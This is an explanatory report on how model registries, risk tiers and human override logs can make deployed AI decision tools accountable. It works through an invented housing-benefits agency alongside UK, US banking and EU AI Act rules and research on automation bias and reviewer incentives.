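# Model registries and human override logs as accountability tools for deployed AI systems

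## What registries, risk tiers and override logs record

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people increasingly keep written records of those systems. A registry lists the systems or models in use. A risk tier is the class of risk assigned to a system, which determines how much scrutiny and disclosure it gets. An override log records, case by case, what a system recommended, what a person then decided and, where the organisation requires it, why. Governments, bank supervisors and data-protection regulators ask for such records, in some places by law, hoping that somebody will later have to answer for what the system and its users did.

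Whether registries and override logs make deployed AI systems accountable depends on three questions that are easy to confuse. These are whether a record exists, whether the human decision it documents was a good one, and whether anyone had to answer for that decision because of the record. An agency can fully document a bad decision, and the file may never be read.

### An invented benefits agency

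Take an invented agency that pays housing support. Its software scores every new claim and recommends either "investigate" or "do not investigate". A caseworker sees the recommendation and decides. The agency publishes this entry about the tool:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Claim Review Flag |
| Owner | Director of Claims Integrity |
| Purpose | To pick out new claims that merit investigation |
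| Model | Version 3.1, a classifier trained on past investigations |
| Human role | A caseworker decides on every claim |
| Tests | Yearly check of accuracy and of error rates by age group |
| Appeals | Through the agency's ordinary procedure |
| Risk tier | High |
| Last updated | 12 January 2026 |

In the playbook for its AI risk framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the typical way to assign a risk tier, which is to multiply the estimated impact of a failure by its likelihood and place the score on a scale, such as red, amber and green. The invented agency rates impact at 5 out of 5, because a needless investigation can hold up someone's rent, and likelihood at 3 out of 5. The tool therefore scores 15, and the agency treats any score of 12 or more as high. If its staff had rated likelihood at 2, the tool would have scored 10 and been placed in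 a lower tier, with less scrutiny.

US bank supervisors sort models by "materiality". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, bases materiality on both exposure (how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output) and purpose. A bank may do little more than identify and monitor an immaterial model, while a material one warrants more rigorous oversight.

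Inside the agency, the override log for one morning in March 2026 has three rows:

| Case | Model version | Recommendation | Decision | Reason | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 3.2 | Investigate | Investigate | None required | 9 seconds |
| 1042 | 3.2 | Investigate | Do not investigate | "Income rise is a one-off back payment, payslip on file" | 14 minutes |
| 1043 | 3.2 | Do not investigate | Investigate | "Same bank account as two closed claims" | 6 minutes |

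In December 2025 the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published a registry entry for a model that looks for fraud in requests for advance benefit payments. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* names a senior responsible owner, states that an employee reviews each request the model flags as high risk, and points claimants to the standard appeal route. DWP withheld the model's version, its architecture and the scale of its use, citing an exemption in freedom-of-information law.

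### Three kinds of registry

People use "registry" for three different things. The agency's entry belongs to an AI register, which is a published list of the AI systems an organisation or government uses, with answers to set questions about each one. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Every source they examined had fields for the system's name and the responsible organisation, but only the US inventory had a field for appeals. The invented entry gives more information than most real ones.

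A model inventory is an internal list of an organisation's models, with the owner, purpose, risk and status of each. It normally includes models that the public never hears about. NIST recommends putting a specific person or team in charge of the inventory, and expects people to be able to use it to find out, for example, when staff last refreshed a model or how many models the organisation is running. The Federal Reserve's guidance extends the inventory to models still under development, and calls for enough information for a bank to understand its risks model by model and in aggregate.

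An engineering model registry is a software store that holds each version of a model and records which version is running. MLflow, a widely used open-source example, numbers the versions, links each one to the training run that produced it, and lets teams assign an alias, a stable name they can later point to a different version.

| Registry | Who reads it | What the reader can find out | In the invented agency |
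|---|---|---|---|
| AI register | Claimants, journalists, legislators | Which systems does the agency use, and for what? | The published entry |
| Model inventory | Managers, risk staff, auditors | Which models do we have, who owns them and how risky are they? | A list of 23 models, of which this is one |
| Engineering model registry | Developers | Which version is running, and how did we build it? | Version 3.2, released in February |

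Nothing forces the three to agree. The agency's public entry still gives version 3.1, while the caseworkers in March were using 3.2.

### Records about a system and records from it

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *about* an algorithmic system from records *from* it. Records about a system, such as specifications, risk assessments and training manuals, cover how people commissioned, built, tested, deployed and monitored it, and broadly set out what should happen. Records from a system show how it actually worked in use, including each output and what users did with it.

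The agency's register entry describes the tool, including how it is designed to be used. Its statement that "a caseworker decides on every claim" would read the same whether caseworkers weighed each claim for ten minutes or clicked through it in nine seconds. Only the log, which the tool generates as caseworkers use it, can distinguish the two. But the three log rows don't show whether the agency ever tested version 3.2 for errors by age group.

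Chappidi and colleagues also distinguish passive recording, which software does automatically, from active recording, which needs a person to type something in. A single log row combines both, because the software fills in the version, the recommendation and the time, while the caseworker enters the reason. How accurate and complete that reason is depends on the caseworker's candour and patience.

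### What counts as an override

Lenders were counting overrides long before the current interest in AI. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), written for examiners at the US bank deposit insurer, uses the word for exceptions to a bank's credit-scoring rules. Lending to an applicant below the cut-off score is a "low-side" override, while a "high-side" override, according to the Open Risk Manual, an online reference wiki, is turning down someone the system would accept. The FDIC was mostly concerned that staff would override the scores too often, which amounted to having no cut-off, and examiners had to check that managers reviewed the override reports. Current interest in override logs often starts from the opposite concern, that people will defer to the machine too readily, but override counts can be used to check for both problems.

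An override is a human decision that departs from what the AI system recommended. For a case to count, the person must have received a recommendation on it and made a decision rather than leaving it open, and that decision must fall outside the actions the organisation defined in advance as following the recommendation. Cases 1042 and 1043 clearly meet these conditions. Other cases are harder to classify, and the best-documented ones come from medicine, where software has issued warnings to doctors for decades. The alerts in the studies below followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but the difficulty of recording the response is the same.

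Suppose the tool recommends an investigation and the caseworker only phones the claimant for a missing payslip. The agency has to decide whether this partial change counts as an override. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, report a similar case from a trial across 15 primary care clinics. Their alert proposed treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure, and doctors had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it. One of the listed reasons was "will order different dose". Doctors who chose it agreed with the treatment and disagreed only about the amount, but the log counted an override. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system*, a study of medication alerts in an emergency department, used different rules for different alerts. A doctor could resolve a dose warning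 by changing the dose or the drug, but a drug-interaction warning only by replacing the drug. The benefits agency likewise needs to define what counts as following each recommendation. If following "investigate" means opening a formal investigation, the phone call is an override, and the log should record the call so that nobody mistakes it for a flat refusal.

Samal and colleagues report that doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%) and deferred another 14.6% by choosing "remind me next visit". The three most common override reasons were that the doctor would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These reasons account for 650 of the 742 overrides. They seem much more like postponements than refusals, and counting them as postponements lowers the override rate to 7.4%. Both rates are correct under their own definitions of an override.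 A cleaner practice is to log a delay as pending, set a deadline, and count an override only if the person has not followed the recommendation by then.

When doctors clicked "accept" on an alert, the proposed orders went into a basket, and the doctors signed only about a third of them. Some doctors prescribed the recommended treatment later by another route. The definition above requires a log of decisions, so a log of clicks is not enough.

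Some alerts appear on the screen and require no response, so doctors can ignore them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) studied alerts of this type in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. An earlier study by the same group, using only log data, had put the override rate at 61.9%. When the group read the patients' records, they found that some doctors had withdrawn an order after an alert and then placed the identical order again. They counted any repeat within 48 hours as an override and got a rate of 92.9%. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the later study picked alerts that doctors often overrode and the hospital had changed its alert rules in between. Still, many of the apparent acceptances were overrides. Going ahead after an alert counts as an override because the decision departs from the alert, but the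 log cannot show whether the doctor rejected the alert or never read it.

The employee who reviews a request flagged by DWP's model does not know that a model flagged it, and DWP mixes in randomly chosen requests as a control group. An employee who approves a flagged request disagrees with the model but does not override it, because the employee never received its recommendation. Such a disagreement may be more informative than an override, because the employee decided without relying on the model.

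**Unconsidered acceptances.** Case 1041 is an acceptance, but the reviewer may have barely considered it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, gives the example of a manager who rejects a job candidate with a click because an automated process produced a low score. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor seems to have signed a pre-ticked medication order by mistake. One came to light because the patient noticed an unfamiliar drug on a visit summary. An ordinary log records such an order in the same way as a carefully weighed agreement. Time spent is only a weak clue, since nine seconds may be enough for an obvious case.

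### The missing denominator

Some organisations log only the overrides. The practice seems economical, as these are the cases with something to explain, but it makes the override rate impossible to calculate. The rate is the share of recommendations that people reject:

override rate = overrides ÷ all recommendations on which a person decided

The override rate in the agency's three rows is two out of three. An overrides-only log would omit case 1041, leaving a count of two overrides and no way to calculate the rate. Forty overrides in a month could mean that caseworkers reject 80% of the tool's recommendations (if there were 50) or 1% (if there were 4,000). Case 1041 is also the row that a reader worried about automation bias would most want to see.

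ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, calls for a log of overrides with reasons under one heading and a log of human review decisions in general under another. An organisation that kept only the first would know how many decisions its reviewers overrode, but not what share of the decisions they reviewed.

Even with a complete log, the rates calculated from it depend on the choice of denominator. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025) reports both the share of all scored requests that the model flagged and the share of flagged requests that a person then refused. The second rate does not measure fraud among requests the model let through, but the random control group helps to assess it. DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk, a comparison it could not have made from flagged cases alone.

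### Accountability as a relationship

None of these records amounts to accountability, at least under the definition that much of this literature uses. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, which can be a person or a body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and they can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failing and leave parliament to press the minister.

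Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping and to the Domesday Books, for which William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Today, authorities owe an account to citizens instead. Bovens argues that transparency is not enough for accountability because it "does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum". Anyone can read the agency's register entry, but a dissatisfied reader has no right to question the Director of Claims Integrity. If the investigation in case 1041 delays a claimant's rent, however, the claimant can complain to an ombudsman. The ombudsman can request the log row, ask why the caseworker spent nine seconds on it, and publish a critical finding. That process involves an actor, a forum, an account, a judgement and a possible consequence.

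Different forums need different records. A court reviewing one claimant's case needs the log entry for that claimant, whereas an auditor needs the whole log, including cases where the human reviewer accepted the tool's output. Members of parliament may first need the register to learn that the tool exists.

So many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders struggle to say who answers for it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In case 1041, the candidates include the caseworker, the manager who set the caseload, the developers who released version 3.2 and the director named as owner. A forum may hold the organisation itself to account, or its head, or every member collectively, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. The choice of record can influence this, because the register leads first to the director and the log to the caseworker.

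## Theory: how a record could make someone answerable, and how it could fail

A record supplies neither the forum nor the possible consequences that Bovens's definition requires. Anyone who expects the benefits agency's register entry to make the agency answerable must therefore believe five further things:

1. The agency lists the tool.
2. The entry is true, and stays true.
3. A forum reads it.
4. The forum knows enough to judge what the agency did.
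5. Consequences can follow from that judgement, and they reach the right person.

The argument for an override log has the same structure, except that it starts with caseworkers recording their decisions. Each premise matters only if the earlier ones hold, so the whole argument is less likely to hold than any single premise. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

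### Listing the system truthfully

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public AI registers in September 2020. *Public AI Registers* (Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio, 2020), the white paper behind the project, urged governments to document all their algorithmic systems so that citizens could understand and object to them. It counted more than thirty AI projects in the two cities, but the registers held only eight entries in total when *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) criticised the scheme. Some of the other projects may have been too early in development to list, since the cities published only systems that had reached at least a pilot.

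Cath and Jansen object more to the selection of entries than to their number. Listing was voluntary, and neither register covered welfare or law enforcement, where critics most often find algorithmic discrimination. Amsterdam's entry on automated parking control left out the scanning vehicles that private companies operated. Its entry on crowd monitoring omitted police trials of facial recognition at the same locations. By August 2021 the city had removed that entry from the register's front page, for reasons Cath and Jansen found unclear.

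They also thought governments would probably never list their most sensitive systems. That prediction has failed in at least one case, because DWP now publishes an entry for a model used to look for benefit fraud. But DWP left out key details, which shows that an agency can satisfy the first premise while withholding what a critic would need for the fourth.

The second premise depends largely on the organisation's care and honesty, because it also writes the account it owes. Even if no outsider reads the record, a team that must write down its assumptions and risks may notice a problem while doing so. Haataja and colleagues report that many government algorithms had no such documentation, or that only the development team had it.

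### Does anyone have to read it?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi defended the two registers in an editorial letter within a month of their launch, and *Dutch Comfort* is a reply to that letter. He welcomed the registers for presenting AI as an ordinary public utility and for encouraging a culture in which people watch the systems that serve them. He largely did without the third premise, arguing that the mere possibility of someone watching "is sufficient to make a positive difference" to what officials do.

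Cath and Jansen answer that research often finds "watching the watchers" insufficient to hold powerful bodies to account. They add that Dutch campaigners were investigating government algorithms long before any register existed, and had already won a court case against a welfare-fraud system that the state disclosed little about. They call the enthusiasm for registers "ethics theater", comparing it to security measures that reassure travellers without protecting them. Their deeper complaint is that a city that registers a system after adopting it has skipped the argument about whether to use the system at all.

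Floridi's claim is about deterrence, which depends on what officials expect. An official who thinks a journalist might read an entry has a reason to take care over it. That reason fades if several years pass and no journalist asks about it, so potential readers can substitute for actual ones only for a while. The court case is weaker evidence against registers than it first appears. The campaigners managed without a register, but they had to know that the system existed, and people can learn from a register about systems that have not yet caused a scandal.

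The two sides agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Floridi accepts that transparency alone may not produce trust, Cath and Jansen call the registers a laudable first step, and Haataja and colleagues write that a register is "not a solution in itself". They disagree about whether publishing a list of tools makes debate about their use more likely or makes the matter seem settled.

### Readers who can judge

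An organisation could publish all its documentation and code without its audience learning anything from them. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) start from this problem in *Transparent to whom?* and conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people who are interested enough to look and able to understand what they find. They draw on Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who reject the idea that transparency is a characteristic of a model. On that view, people and algorithms produce transparency together in a particular context of use. The same register entry can therefore be informative to a statistician and useless to a claimant.

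Kemper and Kolkman also warn that inspecting code has limits even for experts. Programmers seldom write discrimination into a model directly, but it can emerge as the model learns from data, and a line-by-line review would then miss it. This is a reason for the benefits agency to give auditors the override log and case outcomes, where a pattern of unfair recommendations would be visible.

Chappidi and colleagues say a useful account must be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible to the forum, and relevant to the relationship between actor and forum. These conditions can conflict. A complete log of 50,000 decisions is more accurate than a two-page summary, but a parliamentary committee could make little use of it.

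### Can reviewers do what the policies assume?

A common response to worries about government algorithms is to have a person make the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they imply that reviewers must be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and consider other information without relying on the algorithm.

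Green argues that these policies assume abilities most reviewers lack. In the research Green surveys, people struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and when they depart from it they usually make matters worse. Explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Reviewers are also likely to struggle because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than staff do and then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes, which is harder than making a prediction unaided.

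If Green is right, an agency could satisfy every premise about its records and still be recording a safeguard that doesn't work. Green thinks such a safeguard causes harm, because the promise of human review makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt.

Green concedes that the extent to which better design could improve oversight is an open empirical question. Measures worth testing include having reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation, and requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. One evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff did override many of its errors. Green also wants agencies to track overrides, for instance to check them for racial disparities. Without a log, an agency can hardly discover that its reviewers are poor at overriding. Green objects to treating the log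 as proof that oversight works, but the log can still be used as evidence about whether it does.

Some critics think that certain tools, such as police facial recognition, are unjust however accurate they are. Their objection would still apply if human reviewers became excellent, and better oversight would make such tools harder to oppose.

### Who takes the blame

The fifth premise can fail because nobody faces consequences or because the wrong person does. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage, and coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the second failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by EPIC, a network of ethnographers, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

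Green describes a case in which Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds that the leaders who chose such a system were more responsible than the officers who relied on it.

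An override log could make this worse. If an agency logs only names, decisions and times, it collects evidence mainly against its most junior staff. In case 1041, the easiest fact to extract is that a particular caseworker accepted a recommendation in nine seconds. But the log can also protect that caseworker if the agency records the conditions of the decision. If it shows that managers assigned 300 claims that day and that the screen did not indicate the tool's error rate, an ombudsman has grounds for investigating more senior people.

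### What a log does to a reviewer's incentives

Reviewers who know that a log may bring them blame will take that into account when they decide. In a simple model, a caseworker must either accept or override the tool's output, and exactly one of the two is right. A wrong decision of either kind brings the caseworker a loss L, made up of guilt, complaints and rework. Writing a reason takes time and effort c, and the agency requires one only for overrides. A wrong override brings extra blame k, because the caseworker went against the tool and put that in writing. Let p be the caseworker's estimate of the probability that the tool is wrong.

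Accepting costs L whenever the tool is wrong, so its expected cost is pL. Overriding always costs c, and costs a further L + k whenever the tool was right, so its expected cost is (1 − p)(L + k) + c. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

p > (L + k + c) ÷ (2L + k)

With no log and no extra blame, c and k are zero and the threshold is 0.5, so the caseworker overrides whenever the tool is more likely wrong than right. With L = 10, c = 1 and k = 5, the threshold rises to 16 ÷ 25, or 0.64. If the agency demands reasons for acceptances too, c applies equally to both choices and cancels out, so the threshold falls to 15 ÷ 25, or 0.60. The table shows the results for a caseworker who estimates p at 0.62.

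| Rule | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of overriding | Threshold | Choice at p = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No log, no extra blame | 6.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 | Override |
| Reasons for overrides only | 6.2 | 6.7 | 0.64 | Accept |
| Reasons for every decision | 7.2 | 6.7 | 0.60 | Override |
| Reasons for every decision, and equal blame for wrong acceptances | 10.3 | 6.7 | 0.50 | Override |

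In the second row, the caseworker accepts a recommendation they believe is probably wrong. Leaving aside paperwork and blame, that choice raises the expected loss due to error from 3.8 to 6.2, but the log will record it as an ordinary acceptance. Under a one-way rule of this kind, UK Home Office staff using one immigration tool must explain themselves only when they reject its recommendation.

Most of the distortion comes from blame. With only the burden of writing a reason (c), the threshold would be 0.55, and asking for reasons for acceptances as well as overrides removes that part entirely. To remove the rest, managers would have to treat a wrong acceptance as seriously as a wrong override, which redesigning the form cannot achieve. In extreme cases, paperwork can still distort decisions more than blame does. If the burden of writing a reason outweighs the caseworker's stake in getting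 the decision right (c greater than L), the threshold exceeds 1 and the caseworker will not override even when certain that the tool is wrong.

The model holds p fixed, but having to give reasons may change it. A caseworker who would have clicked through case 1041 might put p at 0.1. If required to cite something from the file, the same caseworker opens it, sees a payslip that explains the discrepancy, and raises p to 0.9, well above every threshold in the table. The requirement has then caused an override. This benefit depends heavily on when the agency asks for reasons. If only overrides need them, the extra scrutiny falls on cases the caseworker already doubted, and the acceptances made in nine seconds get none. Experiments on required reasons test how much people's decisions change.

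Some good reasons are also hard to write down. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher Nguyen discusses the worry that people who must justify themselves in public will invent reasons. Nguyen thinks it would be worse if honest experts restricted themselves to reasons that outsiders can follow, and so stopped using the expertise they were hired for. An experienced caseworker may sense that a claimant is confused rather than dishonest, without being able to point to a document. For that caseworker c is high, so the log discourages an override based on knowledge the tool lacks. But prejudice can also feel like experience, and requiring written reasons will discourage some overrides based on prejudice as well.

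### When the recommendation itself changes preferences

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, developed a more general theory of the same problem. In their theory a recommendation provides information, as economists usually assume, but it also sets a default. A decision-maker who departs from the default and turns out to be wrong suffers an additional loss, which corresponds to k. If both kinds of error carry a loss of 10 and the additional loss is 5, their formula gives the same threshold of 0.60. In an extension they consider a fixed loss for any departure, which corresponds to c, and they too find that a person may then follow a recommendation known to be wrong.

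As the additional loss grows, people provably follow recommendations at least as often, and the expected quality of their decisions never improves, because they act on less of what they alone know. If the loss is large and the tool has much less information than the person, giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none.

The additional loss has an institutional source and a psychological one. Departures from the recommendation that end badly attract audits, lawsuits and criticism. People also tend to feel losses more keenly than gains, measured from some reference point, and the recommendation may provide that point. If losses weigh one and a half times as much as gains, an error with a loss of 10 carries an additional loss of 5, the k used above, when it goes against the recommendation. This psychological effect would operate without any log, so an agency that abolished its log would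 not necessarily get back to a threshold of 0.5.

McLaughlin and Spiess also expect the penalty to be greater for one kind of override than the other. A judge who releases a defendant against advice may see that person commit a crime, whereas nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In the benefits agency, a caseworker who overrides "investigate" risks missing a fraud that later comes to light, while one who overrides "do not investigate" risks an unnecessary investigation that may draw little notice. If k applies only to overrides of "investigate", the thresholds are 0.64 and 0.55, and the log makes caseworkers more likely to investigate.

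As a remedy, they suggest withholding the recommendation when the algorithm is unsure. The caseworker would then decide without a default, and the override rate would not include these cases.

All this assumes that the reviewer and the organisation want the same thing and that the reviewer's estimate of p is sound. McLaughlin and Spiess note that when the two disagree about how serious each kind of error is, a push towards the recommendation may improve decisions. It can also help when the reviewer misjudges p. Suppose caseworkers put p at 0.62, but the tool is wrong only 40% of the time. The expected loss from errors is then 4 for accepting and 6 for overriding, so a log that deters the override prevents harm. If Green's reading of the evidence is right, such cases may be common. The effect of a burden on overrides therefore depends on how well a particular group of reviewers judges the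 tool, which an agency would need to find out before choosing its rules.

### Why a target override rate invites gaming

As Green points out, European data-protection authorities and the ICO warn in their guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. This gives organisations a reason to care about the override rate itself, and a manager might respond by setting a minimum.

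If the agency's tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 40 of them wrong, and managers want caseworkers to override 10%, even perfect caseworkers would have to reject 60 sound recommendations along with the 40 errors. In the incentive model, a target works like a reward for each override. A reward worth 6 lowers the threshold for overriding from 0.64 to 0.40, so caseworkers override some recommendations they believe are probably right.

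Staff also have easier ways to meet a minimum override rate, such as logging a phone call about a missing payslip as an override or rejecting recommendations where little is at stake. Under a maximum rate, which a lender worried about its cut-off score might impose, they can accept a recommendation on screen and undo the decision later. Some of the Seoul doctors did much the same with repeated orders, even though they had no target to meet. Chappidi and colleagues explain such behaviour with Philip Agre's theory of "capture", from the early 1990s. According to this theory, an organisation must divide work into units that a computer can record before it can track the work by computer, and the people doing the work then begin to adapt it to the tracking.

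Green objects to expecting frequent overrides because if a tool is so unreliable that people must regularly reject its advice, the agency should improve it or stop using it. A low override rate may mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking its advice. To find out which, the agency could have a second caseworker decide a random sample of claims without seeing the tool's recommendations, then compare those decisions with the log.

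## What the rules require organisations to record

Many rules require an organisation to let a person reject an AI system's recommendation, but far fewer require it to record that someone did so. The most detailed recording rules applied to credit scoring in US banks, and regulators withdrew them in April 2026.

Rules also differ in which systems an organisation must list, how it sorts them by risk, and who may see the records.

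### Override reports in US banks

In its 1997 bulletin *Credit Scoring Models*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, wanted banks to produce a special report tracking every override by reason, so that managers could check whether overrides followed policy and how the resulting loans turned out. It distinguished three types of override. Policy overrides follow special rules that managers set for certain applications, informational overrides rest on facts the model lacks, such as an applicant's large deposits at the bank, and intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". The OCC also expected each bank to set a maximum override rate and to phase out overrides the bank could not show to be effective.

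The bulletin also defined the high-side override rate as the share of applicants above the cut-off score whom the bank declined, and the low-side rate as the share of applicants below it whom the bank approved. Suppose 800 applicants score above the cut-off and staff decline 40 of them, while 200 score below it and staff approve 30. The high-side rate is 5% and the low-side rate is 15%. A pooled rate of 7% would hide the fact that staff are three times as likely to override a score below the cut-off as one above it.

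Some banks had replaced the single cut-off score with a band, for example from 190 to 210, sent applications within it to an analyst, and left those cases out of their override analysis. The OCC thought this inappropriate and told banks to use the upper score as the cut-off, so that an approval at 205 would count as a low-side override. The benefits agency would have the same gap in its records if it followed McLaughlin and Spiess's suggestion to withhold recommendations when the tool's prediction is uncertain. It would have good reason to log those decisions separately, because they show how caseworkers handle the hardest claims.

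Unlike a list of decisions and reasons, a report on how overrides performed gives evidence about whether the human decisions were good. However, the OCC noted that the creditworthiness of accepted applicants may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months. The evidence also covers only accepted applicants, since those whom staff turned down never get the chance to repay that bank or default on it.

OCC examiners could question banks about the reports. They could compare applicants who had received loans through overrides with applicants from a legally protected group who had similar scores but were refused. If the refused applicants were equally well qualified, the bank might have broken fair-lending law. The OCC therefore advised banks to specify who could override a score and when.

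### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, extended this kind of supervision from credit scores to quantitative models generally. Banks were to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired, and to review each model at least once a year. The OCC's *Model Risk Management*, a handbook for examiners, reproduced the fuller guidance attached to the letter. Under that guidance, one party in each bank should maintain a firm-wide inventory showing when staff last updated each model, who is responsible for it, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. The handbook's list of suggested fields added the model version. Internal auditors were to check whether the inventory was accurate and complete.

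The joint guidance, which the OCC (2011) also published as its own bulletin, covered overrides in every kind of model as well. Banks were to document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them, and "track and analyze override performance". In 1997 the OCC had worried that excessive overrides defeated the purpose of having a model. By 2011 it instead regarded a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, as a sign that the bank should revise the model, so an override log could reveal problems with developers' work as well as loan officers' decisions.

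On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance describes maintaining a model inventory as "common industry practice", whereas SR 11-7 said that banks should maintain one. Regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick.

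The new definition of a model covers only complex methods and excludes software that applies fixed rules with no underlying statistical, economic or financial theory. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with some independence. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan files must therefore work out suitable controls from its general risk management. The agencies said in the OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of such systems.

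Orrick notes that the detailed discussion of override analysis is gone. The OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin and its examiners' handbook on the same day, so three documents on tracking overrides lapsed together. As of June 2024, the FDIC was also telling its examiners to expect managers to review reports on how overrides performed. A bank can continue its reports, and fair-lending law still gives it a reason to, but a bank that stops can no longer be faulted for departing from the OCC's withdrawn instructions.

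SR 26-2 also states that failure to comply with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". In Bovens's terms, this seems to weaken accountability by removing a possible consequence, though the change is smaller than it looks because the agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 against criticising banks merely for departing from guidance. The agencies can also still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. An examiner who finds no override report must now connect its absence to such a violation or practice, which is harder than pointing to a missing document.

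### How a bank decides which models matter

Under SR 26-2, a bank assesses a model's risk in two steps. It first determines materiality from the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure can be a number, such as the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher. The bank then considers materiality together with inherent risk, which grows with the model's complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and weaknesses in its data.

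Suppose a bank uses a simple scorecard for most of its mortgage lending and a complex neural network to choose which customers receive a leaflet. The scorecard has high materiality and modest inherent risk, while the network has the reverse. The scorecard warrants closer oversight because the bank would lose far more if it failed. Light monitoring may be enough for the network, as long as the bank watches for any change that would make the network material. The agencies give no formula for combining the two steps and no fixed number of tiers, so two banks could reasonably place the same model differently.

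A model's materiality rating also depends on whose losses count. In 2011 the Federal Reserve defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused models, and gave financial loss as one example. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies now define it as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Under that definition, wrongly refusing a family a loan adds little to model risk if it costs the bank almost nothing. A materiality rating is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can harm the people it assesses, although consumer and fair-lending law protects them separately.

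### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is concerned first with the people AI systems affect. It applies to both private and public organisations, but its main record-keeping duties are not yet in force. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight bodies as reasons for changing the Act. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

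The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about public benefits, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI embedded in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, therefore, the Act does not yet require a benefits agency to register a high-risk tool or keep its logs.

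Three articles deal with logs once the rules apply:

- Article 12 requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to build high-risk systems so that they record events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.
- Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

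Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But none of these articles expressly requires an organisation to record overrides. The benefits agency could log every score its tool produced and still have no record of what caseworkers decided, especially if they enter their decisions in a separate program.

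The Act comes closest to requiring an override log in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. At least two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The log must identify these people, but the Act's minimum requirements for the log do not include their reasons.

Technical standards could still specify fuller logs, but according to the European Parliament, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, and it covered quality management. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for anyone who wants to challenge a decision. If the agency kept the log row for case 1041 only that long, it could delete the row in September 2026, before a slow complaint reached the ombudsman.

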